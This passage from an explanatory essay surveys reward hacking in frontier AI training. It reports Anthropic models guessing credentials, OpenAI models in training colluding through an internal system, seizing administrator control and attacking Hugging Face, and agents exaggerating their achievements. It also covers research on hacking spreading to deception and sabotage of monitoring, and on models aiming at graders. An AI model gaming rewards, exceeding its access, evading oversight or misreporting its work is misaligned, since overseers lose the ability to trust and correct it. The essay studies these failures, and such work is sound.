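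The training method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero shows how strong this effect can be. If one run in sixteen succeeds, that run gets a training signal of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The signal for a success grows as successes become rarer. Anthropic may calculate its signals differently, but any method that strengthens whatever earns the most reward will have an effect in the same direction.

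The habit carried over to new tasks. When Anthropic tested its models on computer tasks where this fault had not appeared in training, the models tried to guess credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 attempted more extreme workarounds in about 20% of runs. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

Anthropic had looked for such openings before training, but with older, weaker models that could not find some of the hacks. Formal models of an overseer who knows less than the AI predict this sort of failure. Anthropic has since removed the affected environments, added training that discourages hacking, and found that weaker models find more of the hacks when given more computing power.

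In a more serious, multi-step case at OpenAI, by Rogero's account, models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026. OpenAI closed the gaps and continued training, but the models found a new way to communicate. Shortly afterwards, they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

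This resembles the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. MONA's developers had advised against using it while people could still catch most hacks in time. It is harder to assume people can do that after a hack went unnoticed for two months.

### What else models learn from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack in its production training environments. Rogero reports that these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

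Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it has permission, so it does not learn to disobey. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why this works and have found gaps in it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Models that hacked after inoculation prompting scored about as well as models that had never hacked. The researchers also trained the model on synthetic documents to teach it that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment as the prompts had. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor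 guide to what controls its behaviour, which is one difficulty with AI-belief scoring.

Cheating does not always spread in this way. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports that another model showed no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on some of the tests from Anthropic's study. The model did take some misaligned actions in other settings, but its reasoning there did not resemble that of a model with a generally malicious character.

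### Learning to aim at the grader

Turner objected to agents that aim at high grades, but not to ordinary training with rewards, because an agent can learn from grades without caring about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a real model had come to care about its grades in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the user, or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then measured

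grader gap = (how often the first copy uses style A) − (how often the second copy uses style A),

where the grader prefers style A in the first copy's documents and opposes it in the second's. If the first copy used style A 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its user would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow over the training run. Gaps stayed closer to zero when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. A similar change over training appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In the late version of o3, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than it did in the early version.

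These versions of o3 came from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. But the result weakens Turner's exemption, because training on rewards can accidentally produce something close to Christiano's Arthur, with an automatic grader in place of the thoughtful and well-equipped Hugh.

Anthropic has also checked whether its models think about being graded. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though its instructions did not mention one. The rate stayed fairly steady during training, and was around 5% in environments for teaching good conduct. Anthropic does not think the model was exploiting the grader in most of these cases.

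### Long tasks and late outcomes

Developers disclose less about how they score work whose results take a long time to appear. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes rating one response at a time. It gives no weights for the different signals and does not discuss tasks that last days. Anthropic says its automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks.

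METR, an outside tester, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that on tasks where agents could not easily make steady, measurable progress, they made critical errors, justified doing easier versions of the task, and exaggerated what they had achieved. A grader who relied on an agent's own account of such work would reward the exaggeration.

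It is unclear from what developers have published whether any of them limits how far back reward flows, or rewards approval instead of outcomes. Anthropic's description of the login problem suggests that it did neither in those tasks. Anthropic says the environments favoured whole runs in which the model took destructive actions, as one would expect if a reward at the end strengthened every earlier step. The remedies it describes improve how success is measured and discourage known kinds of hacking. One commentator writes in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* that the company has also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning.

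Outsiders cannot easily test which remedy would work. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that people usually discover reward hacking in leading models after the fact, and developers keep the training methods secret. They therefore trained small open models in simple grid worlds, where a visible reward differed from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two, and assigning credit more precisely to individual steps did not fix it. This fits Jia and colleagues' proof that step rewards cannot remove a flaw in the outcome measure. The experiment does not show whether MONA's proposal to block later rewards altogether would have helped.

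Companies also influence what outsiders publish. METR let the four companies withdraw from its assessment without announcement and remove non-public information from the report. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships.

Even a fully open company can report only the failures it has found. After Claude models tried to hack real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Most known cases came to light through visible signs, such as user complaints about flattery and goblins or a system crash. A model that satisfied its graders with poor work would produce no such sign if its users never learned the work was poor. So published cases cannot establish which scoring standard fails least often,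 since some failures are much easier to notice than others.
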